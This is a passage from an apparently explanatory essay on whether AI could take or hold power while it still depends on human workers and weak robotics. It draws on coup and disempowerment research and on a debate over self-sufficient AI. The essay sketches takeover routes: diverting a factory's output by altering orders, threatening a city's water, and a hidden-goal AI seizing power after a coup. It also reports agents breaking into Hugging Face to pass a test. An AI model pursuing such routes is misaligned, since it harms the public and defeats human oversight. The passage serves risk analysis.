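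On the ground, drones depend on people. Someone charges or changes the batteries, replaces broken propellers and attaches the load. Automatic charging stations can take over part of this, but they don't remove the limit on flying time. Suppose a small drone flies for 30 minutes and then charges for 60. The share of the fleet that can be in the air at any moment is:

30 ÷ (30 + 60) = one third

A hijacked fleet could therefore do a lot of harm in an afternoon, or watch a city for as long as its ground staff kept working, but it could not maintain itself. If an army had also automated its ground crews, the fleet would not need people to maintain it, and the army would no longer need soldiers who might refuse orders.

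### Automated factories

A factory has the opposite weakness, since its machines can work for years but cannot go anywhere. Some factories, known as "lights-out" factories, run whole shifts without anyone on the floor. Even so, most industrial robots lack the autonomy of newer AI systems, as Perlo and colleagues point out. A typical arm relies on each part arriving in the same position.

Factory machines often report to supervisory computers, and engineers can change their programs over a network, as Booz Allen's agents did with the robot arm. An AI with the same access could halt production or spoil the goods. Getting the machines to make something different is usually much harder. A line that welds car doors has clamps, grippers and conveyors built for car doors, and people would have to replace them before it could make anything else. Workshops full of versatile cutting tools are an exception,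 but someone generally has to load the metal, clamp it in place and change worn tools.

Repairs also need people. Suppose a factory has 500 machines and each breaks down once every 1,000 hours on average. The number of breakdowns per hour would be:

500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5

That is one breakdown every two hours. Many would be simple jams, but robots still mostly fail at new handling tasks such as clearing a jam in an unexpected place. If the staff left, a line might run until its first serious fault or until its materials ran out.

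To obtain a factory's products, an AI would therefore do better to keep the staff and change the orders. In a drone factory, it could raise the production target, order more parts and send the finished drones to another address. The workers would see only an increase in work. This approach misuses connected machines and diverts the labour of an ordinary company, and it requires less of the AI than running an empty factory or assembling a secret workforce. It works only while managers, suppliers and customers fail to notice where the drones are going.

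### Isolated networks

The simplest defence is to leave a machine unconnected, because a remote attacker cannot turn a valve that has only a handwheel. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association said he had deliberately kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because he could not afford to keep it secure (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The NSA and its partner agencies also advise owners to isolate controllers from the internet wherever possible.

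But many owners have chosen convenience. In late July 2026, hackers attacked water systems across the United States. McLaughlin reports that experts and officials suspected Iran, and that the hackers targeted devices exposed to the internet, some of which still had their factory passwords. The country has over 150,000 water and wastewater systems, many of them small and short of money. Their controllers may be decades old. A security fix may not exist, and installing one can require shutting down the plant.

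Disconnecting a machine from outside networks also doesn't isolate it completely. Technicians bring in laptops and new software, and an AI could pay or deceive one of them. If AI wrote the control software, the weakness might already be there when the owner disconnects the machine. An AI outside could not then send new commands, but the faulty program could still stop the machine on a date set in advance. In Booz Allen's test, firewalls and divisions between network zones blocked some of the agents' actions but only delayed others while the agents looked for another route.

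### Manual control

The July attacks are also the best recent evidence of what happens after an attacker gets in. According to the FBI and EPA, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, some of which degraded operations. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the attack stopped a pump. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* says that workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. In the larger city of Plymouth, the attack reached controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff disconnected the controllers and ran the equipment by hand.

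Manual control works well against this sort of attack because each town has its own crew, so thirty towns can recover in about the same time as one. It works less well if the attack destroys equipment, since all thirty may then need the same spare parts, or if a town has hardly any staff, like Cavendish, Vermont, which has two operators. Operators also have to realise that something is wrong before they take over, which makes false readings on a control screen dangerous.

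Owners can build manual control into the equipment. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a setting that reserved control for someone standing at the machine kept the agents from starting a motor remotely. But this option disappears as machines lose their manual controls and workers lose the skill to use them. Vermeer and colleagues similarly argue that after a mass hijacking of robots, there might be too few trained people to repair the damage, because robots had taken over so much of their work.

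The Minnesota attackers were human and apparently looking for easy targets. An AI running many copies could attack more sites at once and respond to each repair, but the people opposing it could still disconnect equipment by pulling out a cable.

### The AI's own electricity

An AI that broke the power grid would also threaten itself. Data centres need electricity, cooling and network connections, and their backup generators need fuel that people deliver. Many data centres also need water. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, told McLaughlin that one purpose of the water attacks may have been to show that Iran could cut off water to American data centres.

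Unless it were already self-sufficient, an AI that caused widespread destruction would destroy the AI production stack, the chain of mines, factories and power stations on which it runs. An AI that plans ahead therefore has a strong reason to avoid such destruction. The same applies to Smith's software strike, because starving technicians would not repair generators.

The restraint is incomplete because an AI could damage one region while its copies ran in another. It could also make threats, which would harm the AI only if it had to carry them out. A threat to black out a continent would be hard to believe if the AI would lose electricity too. A threat against one city's water would be believable, but it might be much less effective once the city's crew had switched to manual control. The most useful threats would be against equipment that takes months to replace and that the AI could do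 without.

An agent that does not plan so far ahead may not be restrained. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, and an agent with a similarly narrow goal might shut down a power station without considering where its own electricity came from. Such a shutdown could be a disaster, but it would be a poor way for an AI to keep control.

An AI also cannot stop an electrician from switching off a data centre by hand just by controlling other machines. It could only delay her, by blocking roads or locking doors, or confuse her about which data centre to switch off.

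## Could an AI hold power while it still needs human workers?

An AI that had gained great power but still needed human workers might have to treat them well, or even do as they asked. The electricians who can switch off its data centre seem to have leverage over it, as do the technicians who replace broken parts and the miners who dig up the metals for new ones. If they all refused to work, the AI would eventually stop running.

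### Physical work as a bargaining chip

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) considers an AI that is cleverer than people but cannot maintain its own hardware. He suggests that people could use their physical abilities as a "bargaining chip", keeping the machines running in exchange for knowledge that improves their lives. People could prolong the AI's dependence by holding back technologies that would let it maintain itself, but Yamakawa thinks this could also cause conflict, because an AI that intended to survive might resist.

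To estimate how long AI would need people, Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that an independent AI would require, such as self-repair and the ability to obtain raw materials. He then asked ChatGPT and Gemini how hard each would be to develop. In four of five trials, the chatbots rated the technologies harder to develop when people helped less, and estimated that some would take more than a century without any help. In the fifth trial, Gemini reversed the order and rated most of them easiest for AI systems alone in space. Yamakawa warns readers not to trust the ratings too much. They are very weak evidence, since Gemini gave opposite answers in two similar trials.

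The bargaining idea doesn't depend on the ratings, but technicians who traded their labour for knowledge might be building their own replacements, since Yamakawa expects human help to bring AI's independence much closer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that such partnerships don't last, because AI's bargaining power grows with its abilities. The model assumes that more capable AI is also more independent. Slow progress in robotics could break that link for a while, which would let people keep their leverage for longer. The paper treats leverage mainly as a way to gain time, and recommends setting up lasting safeguards early because any later deal would reflect the AI's greater power.

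People also have leverage only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, according to the same paper. One town's electricians have little leverage if the AI can move its work to another town. Even workers the AI can't replace have to know what is happening, act together and bear the losses from stopping work. Many might not meet the first condition, because a courier or a maintenance crew may not know that an AI is giving the orders.

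### Rulers and their workers

Rulers have always depended on workers without being under their control. Slave owners lived off the labour of people who had almost no say in anything. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads some power through society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has often made governments treat people better. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less, and tend to be less responsive to them.

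Dependence therefore restrains rulers mostly by limiting how badly they can treat the people they need. It gives those people much less say over what the ruler does with their work. A king who relied on farmers had to leave them enough to eat, but he did not have to consult them before going to war. An AI that relied on technicians would have to keep them healthy and reasonably willing to work, but it could still decide everything else, which would be a takeover.

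### Why workers might not refuse

Workers who knew they were serving an AI and wanted to stop might still keep working. They would face a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all refused, but each person does better by complying.

Suppose 1,000 technicians maintain an AI's data centres, and the AI will lose power if at least 600 of them refuse to work. Each technician values the end of its rule at $50,000, and will get that benefit whether or not she helped to bring it about. Refusing costs her $10,000 in lost wages. Her gain or loss depends on what the others do:

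| Other technicians who refuse | If she refuses | If she keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses $10,000 | No change |
| Exactly 599 | Gains $40,000 | No change |
| 700 | Gains $40,000 | Gains $50,000 |

If everyone refused, each would be $40,000 better off than if nobody did. But refusing pays for one technician only when exactly 599 others refuse, because only then does her choice decide the outcome. If *p* is the chance of that, refusing is worthwhile when:

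$50,000 × *p* > $10,000, so *p* > 20%

The real chance would be far lower. Even if each of the other 999 had a 60% chance of refusing, which is about the most favourable case, the probability that exactly 599 refused would be about 2.6%. Refusing would then bring her an average benefit of about $1,300 but cost her $10,000.

Workers can get round this. A strike fund that replaced nine-tenths of lost wages would cut the cost of refusing to $1,000, making it worthwhile in the most favourable case. A ballot also helps, because nobody has to stop work until enough people have agreed to. Small groups have an advantage too. If the AI relied on five specialists and would lose power only if all five refused, each would know that the others could not succeed without her. Refusing would be worthwhile for her even if there were only a 20% chance that the other four would refuse.

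The AI could also raise the cost of refusing. A $10,000 bonus for everyone who stayed would double it. Paying the bonus to all 1,000 technicians would take $10 million, a quarter of their yearly wages at $20 an hour. The AI could also make refusal seem hopeless. Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed because people think they are certain to and so don't resist. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. An AI that ran the workers' communications could tell each of them that nobody else was willing to strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

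The example treats workers as purely selfish, which makes refusal look rarer than it is. People also go on strike out of loyalty or anger, and some refuse orders at great personal risk or sacrifice. Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor instead. When only a few people refuse, they may achieve little at the time if someone else will do the job, although public anger over the dismissal helped to end Nixon's presidency.

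### Control that people hand over

The technicians in the example know they have a ruler and want to be rid of it. But an AI might gain control without giving people an obvious reason to refuse. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to developing superintelligent AI, argues that people will willingly hand over the economy and infrastructure because AI runs them better. The essay is about AI that far exceeds human intelligence, but it says the process has already begun. In 2016, for example, Google used AI to cut its server-cooling energy by 40%.

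The essay compares two investment firms that use equally good AI to choose trades. One has a team that checks every recommendation until it understands the reasoning. The other follows the AI without checking, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns much more money. If the AI is better than human traders, competition rewards the firm that gives up control. The same pressure would act on a power company or an army. The comparison is weaker where a mistake could be disastrous, since regulators and insurers may insist on human checks.

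People could still turn the AI off, but the author doubts they would. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. Even a short shutdown can therefore be unpopular. But people might accept a much longer one if the reason were a threat from an AI rather than a tribute. The author replies that people would not agree on whether the threat was real.

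Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of control that needs no single powerful AI and no plan to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that money would go elsewhere, and governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies. Like oil states, governments would then have less reason to please their citizens. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so human skills could disappear before AI had fully replaced them.

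The handover of power to AI doesn't require robots in either account. MIRI's author imagines AI making decisions in systems where people and existing machines do the physical work, and Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about AI replacing human thinking. An electrician could keep her job, and perhaps get a pay rise, while an AI decided which buildings received power. She might still take orders from the same company, so she wouldn't have to obey a voice in an earpiece, which Lee doubts people would do.

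Weak robotics would slow part of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. As long as employers needed electricians and builders, those workers would keep earning wages, spending money and paying taxes. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before the machines can do everything. The model is an illustration rather than a forecast, but if it is right, workers could lose most of their economic power while they were still useful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robots stayed clumsy for decades, people who work with their hands might keep their bargaining power long after managers and analysts had lost theirs.

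Kulveit and colleagues describe the most extreme outcome, an economy so devoted to AI that people can't afford food or land. This outcome is also harder to reach without robots. An economy that still needed human technicians would have to keep them fed, but people whose work it did not need might still be neglected.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson and colleagues describe how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Today a president attempting this would need the help of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems could replace them and obey only the president. AI could also be secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built it, and build the same loyalty into later systems it helped develop. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or break into military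 computers.

This differs from other forms of loss of control because the AI may be doing what its owner wants. Everyone else would still have lost control, and the owner might lose it later. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could unknowingly use an AI with hidden goals, and that this AI would let the coup succeed and then take power from them.

The authors assume very advanced AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Today's robots are nowhere near replacing people in general handling work. But a coup needs far less than a fully automated army, since a few battalions may be enough if the rest of the armed forces don't intervene. Drones that can watch and attack people might do much of a soldier's job without manual dexterity.

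Some of the paper's routes to a coup need no military robots. A president could replace civil servants with AI that never objects, use it to watch opponents and enforce laws selectively against them, and remove legal limits on his power one at a time. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad military support. The soldiers are still human, but each believes resisting would be pointless.

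Davidson and colleagues also expect that AI workers could make strikes ineffective after a coup. With today's robots, that is more plausible for strikes by office workers than for strikes by electricians. But a ruler with automated forces might not need to replace the electricians, because he could threaten them without worrying that the police would take their side. Robots that can guard a power station could therefore weaken workers' leverage long before robots can run one.

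The crews who maintain his robots and drones could then leave him defenceless within days by refusing to work. He would probably pay them very well and keep them apart from everyone else.

Human soldiers may refuse to join a coup out of conscience or divided loyalties. Many of the paper's proposed safeguards are meant to keep refusal possible when forces are automated. The paper recommends that AI systems follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise, that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

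### Would a powerful AI need to dominate people?

Bales shows that AI could gain power without people losing it, though the argument so far has assumed otherwise. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over someone else. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains wealth and influence, and her patients gain too. An AI could likewise become able to do a great deal without taking anything away from people.

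Bales thinks an AI would have a reason to seek power over people only within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is capable enough to control them but still stands to gain from their labour or could be threatened by their resistance. An AI too capable to fall in this zone may have no reason to control people, though it could still harm them by taking resources they need. Bales says there may never be an AI in this zone, because any system able to dominate people might already be able to do without them.

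Weak robotics makes it more likely that an AI could control people while still depending on them, because the AI might need human workers to repair its hardware. This dependence would protect people from extermination but also give the AI a reason to rule them.

Even then, force might not be the best way to get their labour. Bales compares AI with countries, which can fight for one another's goods but often find trade cheaper and safer. An AI that paid good wages might get the same work without risking retaliation. But Bales also cites research finding that while trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, trade with many others can raise it, since neither then relies so much on the other. Similarly, an AI that could buy labour anywhere would have less reason to keep the peace with any one country.

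How much control people lost would depend on the AI's goals. Bales contrasts a system that must advise on a single share purchase within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. The first has no use for control over civilisation, while the second might treat human leisure as a waste and protests as a threat. Bales thinks the existing arguments that AI will have such unlimited goals are speculative, and he doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. His analysis weakens the claim that powerful AI must disempower people, but leaves open the possibility that some systems would.

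### Switching off, regulating or replacing the AI

Critics of these scenarios can reply that people could stop an AI without a general strike. A government could order a power company to disconnect a data centre, and a few engineers could carry out the order. This avoids the technicians' problem, because one institution decides and everyone else follows. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, makes the related point that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

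These powers are real, but someone must be willing to use them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians relied more and more on AI to advise them, write their laws and explain what the laws meant. If the AI ran in many countries, shutting it down in one might just move its work to another. Governments would then face their own collective-action problem, since each would suffer all the losses from switching off while its rivals kept the benefits of AI.

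The largest obstacle to turning off an AI may be what people would lose by doing so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to turn off an AI, but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The MIRI essay gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Once people are used to the higher number, removing the AI means letting 100 more patients die each week.

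Replacing the AI would do much less harm than doing without one. If the hospital could switch to a different system that saved 195 lives a week, removing the first would lose five lives instead of 100. MIRI's author notes that AI is making it easier to switch systems, and argues that this is why people will keep choosing the most powerful model. Easier switching also makes a dangerous model easier to abandon, provided that its replacement doesn't share its faults or help it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backup systems, staff who still have the necessary skills, and tested plans for making the change. These preparations would strengthen people's position even if robots became very good, because they make people less dependent on AI whether or not it still needs human workers.

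### Which kinds of dependence restrain an AI?

Workers' power over an AI depends on how few of them would have to agree to stop work, how soon stopping would affect the AI, and whether the AI could get the same thing elsewhere. These factors matter more than the number of workers the AI needs, which is a poor measure of their power.

| What the AI needs | Who could withhold it | How far this restrains the AI |
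|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physical labour | Many scattered workers | Secures pay and tolerable treatment, but little say in decisions |
| A rare skill | A few specialists | Strongly, until others learn the skill |
| Soldiers and officials | People who can refuse orders | Strongly, until AI replaces them |
| Electricity | A power company or government | Strongly, unless the AI can run somewhere else |
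| New chips | A few manufacturers | Slowly, because existing chips keep working |

People could stop an AI most quickly by cutting off its electricity, since a data centre stops once its backup generators run out of fuel. A strike by chip makers and miners would take longer to have an effect, because the AI could keep running on its existing hardware. The strikers might run out of savings within months, so an AI with large stocks of spare parts could wait for them to return.

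Dependence on soldiers and officials has probably limited human rulers the most, because those people could refuse to act against everyone else. AI could escape this kind of dependence more easily than most, since much of an official's work happens on a computer and drones can do some of a soldier's. Weak robotics therefore protects the jobs of electricians and miners more than their ability to refuse orders.

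An AI's need for human workers also wouldn't protect everyone. If it needed ten million workers, it would have a reason to keep them alive, and probably their families too, since harming their families would make the workers harder to control. That reason wouldn't extend to the billions of other people on Earth.

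## Could AI systems keep running without people?

Workers have leverage over an AI only while it needs them. If AI systems could keep running without people, that leverage would disappear, along with the systems' practical reason to keep people alive. But this outcome also requires the most physical competence. An AI can't hire or persuade anyone after everyone has died, so machines would have to do all the physical work.

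*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines self-sufficient AI to include the chips it relies on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry. Whether AI is self-sufficient therefore depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people were still running it when they died, the AI might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra adds that it might find a creative way around the problem.

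### What people do in the AI production stack

The supply chain for AI begins in mines. A few supply quartz pure enough for making chips, and others supply copper and the ores of rarer metals. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), data centres could come to use 2% of the world's copper and silicon and more than a tenth of its gallium. China refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. People operate and repair much of the machinery in mines and refineries, and move materials between sites that may be on different continents.

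Factories then turn silicon into wafers, and lithography machines use light to print circuits on them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, including 40,477 professionals, 24,404 technicians, 10,207 assistants and 8,737 managers, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. It now has more than 90,000, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Fewer than a third of the employees in 2024 were technicians, and AI might do much of the others' work without robots. But some engineers also work on the machines, so job titles don't show how much manual work a factory needs.

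Machines already carry and process wafers in modern chip factories, but maintenance is much less automated. SEMI, the chip industry's trade body, reports that more than 97% of the logistics for components is unsuited to robots, so people still do the last stage of maintenance by hand. It wants the industry to agree on standards in eight areas, including equipment that robots can service and packaging they can handle. To meet them, many companies would have to redesign their products.

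In Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry*, SEMI's Mark da Silva calls a traditional "lights-out" factory unrealistic, but thinks one that can run without intervention "for a period of time" is more achievable. A conference report on SEMI's website is more optimistic, describing the lights-out factory as an engineering roadmap and no longer just an aspiration. Both could be right, because a factory might run unattended for a weekend and still need people to repair it afterward. A self-sufficient AI would have to handle those repairs without people.

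Finished chips go to data centres. Globaïa's *AI Backbone* (2026) puts the number of large sites at a few thousand. Staff there replace failed parts and maintain the cooling, which can take millions of gallons of water a day. The cables linking the sites include roughly 600 undersea systems, which carry about 99% of internet traffic between continents. When an undersea cable breaks, a ship's crew has to find and repair it. An AI could do without some of these cables by keeping its copies on one continent, but it might still need materials from other continents.

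Power stations need people to inspect and repair turbines, and many need deliveries of fuel. Line crews restore the grid after storms. Solar panels would need less attention because they burn no fuel and have few moving parts, though someone would still have to replace batteries and electronics.

Today's stack is much larger than an AI would need just to survive. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and an AI with no customers could drop most of them. It would still need many simpler chips besides AI chips, because robots and power stations use them. It also couldn't shrink every part of the stack in proportion to output. A mine that supplied only 2% of its usual copper would still need diggers, pumps, and people or robots to repair them.

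Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee for the magazine Asterisk, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs chemicals and machine parts, and the companies that make those have suppliers too. Cotra guesses that the present AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it.

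### From barely surviving to doing better without people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones for automating any industry and illustrates them with farming. If nobody could do farm work, today's tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. Taking away only the machines would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

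Applied to the production of AI, the milestones are:

| Milestone | What would happen without people |
|---|---|
| None yet | Production stops |
| Adequacy | Production falls drastically but continues |
| Parity | Production falls less than it would without the AI systems |
| Supremacy | Production rises, because people were only getting in the way |

Adequacy might be enough for AI systems to survive in smaller numbers. Suppose that 5% of AI chips fail each year and that factories without people can make only 10,000 new ones. The number of working chips, *N*, would settle where failures matched production:

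0.05 × *N* = 10,000, so *N* = 200,000

An AI population that started with millions of chips would shrink to that level and then hold steady, provided the mines, factories and power stations lasted. Cotra's definition also requires that the population be able to grow. She expects growth to eventually require new science, new sources of materials, and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms and the AI's own pollution.

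An AI that could make no chips might still last for years. At the same failure rate of 5% a year, half of its chips would still be working after about 13½ years, since 0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5. It could also make its models more efficient so that more copies fitted on its remaining chips. But it would need electricity throughout. So if an AI killed everyone after automating its power supply but before becoming self-sufficient, it might still have years to try to automate the rest of the stack.

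Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. Robots would do much of the work, people would do odd jobs throughout the stack, and it would be unclear how hard those people would be to replace.

### The forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

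Neither Lee nor Cotra calculated these figures from a model. Lee says the question is hard to quantify, and relies on what he has learned from writing about robots and self-driving cars. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She thinks AI will take over AI research first, and that the resulting systems will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

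She also expects companies to start using AI for this work soon after it becomes able to do it. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would probably delay the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because it is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the business. SEMI's figure on components is a reason to doubt this for chip factories, where the robots might be ready well before the parts, packaging and machines they have to handle.

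### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Lee's main evidence is that robots tend to spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that engineers needed time to make them more reliable and easier to repair, and that people still had to maintain them, which left little profit.

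Low profits matter while people are still present because companies decide how many robots to build, and an AI that lost its human workers would start with whatever machines existed. After people had gone, low profits would no longer matter to the AI.

Driverless taxis illustrate a different delay. Lee says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%, or one mistake in 10,000 cases instead of one in 100. Even now that the cars work, Waymo needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them. An AI without human passengers could tolerate more crashes and would need no permits, but it would have to repair or replace every vehicle it wrecked.

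Cotra, by contrast, thinks software held back self-driving cars more than hardware did, and she suspects the same is true of humanoid robots.

### Hands and repairs

Lee thinks robot bodies are also far behind living ones. He admires the human hand for its precise movements and its many touch sensors, which Brooks also stresses. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outdo birds in some ways, but they have no idea how to build a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. A living hand can also heal a cut, which steel and plastic may never be able to do.

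Cotra asks why robots still have poor hands. If nobody knows how to build a good one, the obstacle is serious. But if someone could build a great hand for $100 million and nobody has found it profitable, the obstacle might disappear once demand grew. Lee himself suggests that with enough cheap, reliable robots, people could redesign machines to suit clumsy hands, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

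Poor durability is harder to design around. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out, which few businesses would buy.

For a self-sufficient AI, the limit would be labour. Suppose a robot works for *T* hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes *R* hours of other robots' work, including the work of making the spare parts. Repairs then use up this share of the robots' time:

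*R* ÷ *T*

A robot that ran day and night would work 168 hours a week. If repairing a week's wear took 17 hours of robot labour, the robots would spend about 10% of their time on repairs, which an AI might accept. If it took more than 168 hours, the number of working robots would fall. The repair hours include all the labour behind a replacement part such as a motor, starting with mining the copper. While people run the mines and motor factories, an AI can buy the motor and leave most of that labour to them.

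### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and have a person bring it boxes of parts than to buy a humanoid that can fetch them. He therefore expects people and robots to keep working together in most jobs for a long time. The remaining human work would include climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them.

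These jobs are also scattered. If an AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, Lee says, someone has to be at that mine to do the part the machines cannot. Suppose the stack had 100,000 such sites, and each needed one person on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks the staff required would be:

100,000 × 168 ÷ 40 = 420,000 people

Each of them might work only a few minutes a day. Automating more of the work at every site would not reduce the number of people needed until a site needed nobody at all. The number of sites is invented, and one technician could cover several nearby sites, but the example shows why an AI can still depend on many people when nearly all the work is automated.

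Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do this leftover work. She draws a comparison with mental work. People automated arithmetic and chess separately, but models trained on a wide range of material learned to converse, code and write essays at about the same time. She expects robots to learn many physical skills together in the same way. That would answer Collier's worry that nobody has much incentive to automate obscure suppliers, because a general robot would not need special training for each one.

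Anthropic's index rated about a quarter of physical tasks as beyond any current robot, so robots are still far from being able to do 99% of the work.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee uses the story of a chip industry that loses all its workers but keeps its textbooks to discuss tacit knowledge. He says thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular fault. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* likewise describes maintenance in chip factories as labour-intensive and based on experience.

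Cotra answers that AI could get this knowledge in two ways. Companies might train AI on it before any disaster, because automating the Taiwanese technician's job would be profitable. Or AI might become so good at learning that it could work out how to do the job from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first and then improving.

Lee questions the profit. If a chip factory ran no faster without its workers, the owner would save only their pay. For TSMC, that saving would be at most:

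90,000 employees × $136,000 ≈ $12 billion a year

Cotra thinks building more factories would bring a still larger reward, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Collier adds that a shortage of trained people keeps hampering plans to build chip factories in the United States. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, da Silva says the same of the roughly 70 factories under construction around the world. In the same article, David Park of Tignis, which sells AI software to chipmakers, says AI should support engineers and that companies are wrong to see it as a replacement for staff.

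Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the shortage is mainly of tacit knowledge, since factories have probably automated most routine tasks already. If so, companies have a strong reason to capture what their experts know, but this knowledge is also the hardest part of the work to capture.

Cotra's second answer depends on how quickly an AI could restart the chip factories. Lee thinks it might take people decades to do this from textbooks. If an AI took 30 years, and 5% of its remaining chips failed each year, only about a fifth of them would still work. It would have to learn much faster than Lee expects people to, or have most of the knowledge before people died.

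### Running on cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee also discussed a weaker milestone, in which an AI relies on unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. Cotra thinks thousands of workers might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions.

Cotra and Lee were partly imagining different societies. Cotra said she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, with the people filling gaps in the automation as they do in highly automated factories today. Lee still thought thousands were too few, because of all the scattered jobs. He was unsure of the real number, and at one point said it might be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

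Cotra wants to know how many people an AI would need to keep running because the number affects how an AI might take over. If an AI needs a million people, it needs the cooperation of a large part of society. If it needs a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

But a smaller workforce would also find it easier to organise a strike. The strike's success would depend on whether the AI could supply all the knowledge the work requires through an earpiece. If it could, almost any healthy adult could replace a worker who refused, and the remaining workers would have little leverage however few they were. Workers would have much more leverage if their jobs required tacit knowledge than if they required only manual skill.

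### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would settle their disagreement. Over the next two or three years, Cotra would watch whether robotic hands improve, how fast humanoid robot production grows, and whether general-purpose robot models like Google DeepMind's get better at handling unfamiliar situations. If those models stagnated, she would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later, at least through robots. She also gives some weight to a different route, in which very intelligent AI invents microscopic machines.

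Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him he was wrong, even if their hands worked poorly.

Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of the stack as progress, whether the work went to a humanoid or a robot arm. Lee calls humanoids the "canary in the coal mine". If specialised robots spread quickly but humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people still had a role that was hard to automate.

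The evidence by late 2026 was mixed. Manufacturers had shipped more humanoid robots in nine months than in all of 2025, which fits Cotra's forecast. But most went to entertainment, data collection and research, and shipment counts do not show how long the robots last. SEMI's 97% figure is worth tracking because it measures whether robots can do maintenance in the part of the stack where tacit knowledge matters most.

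### RAND's extinction study

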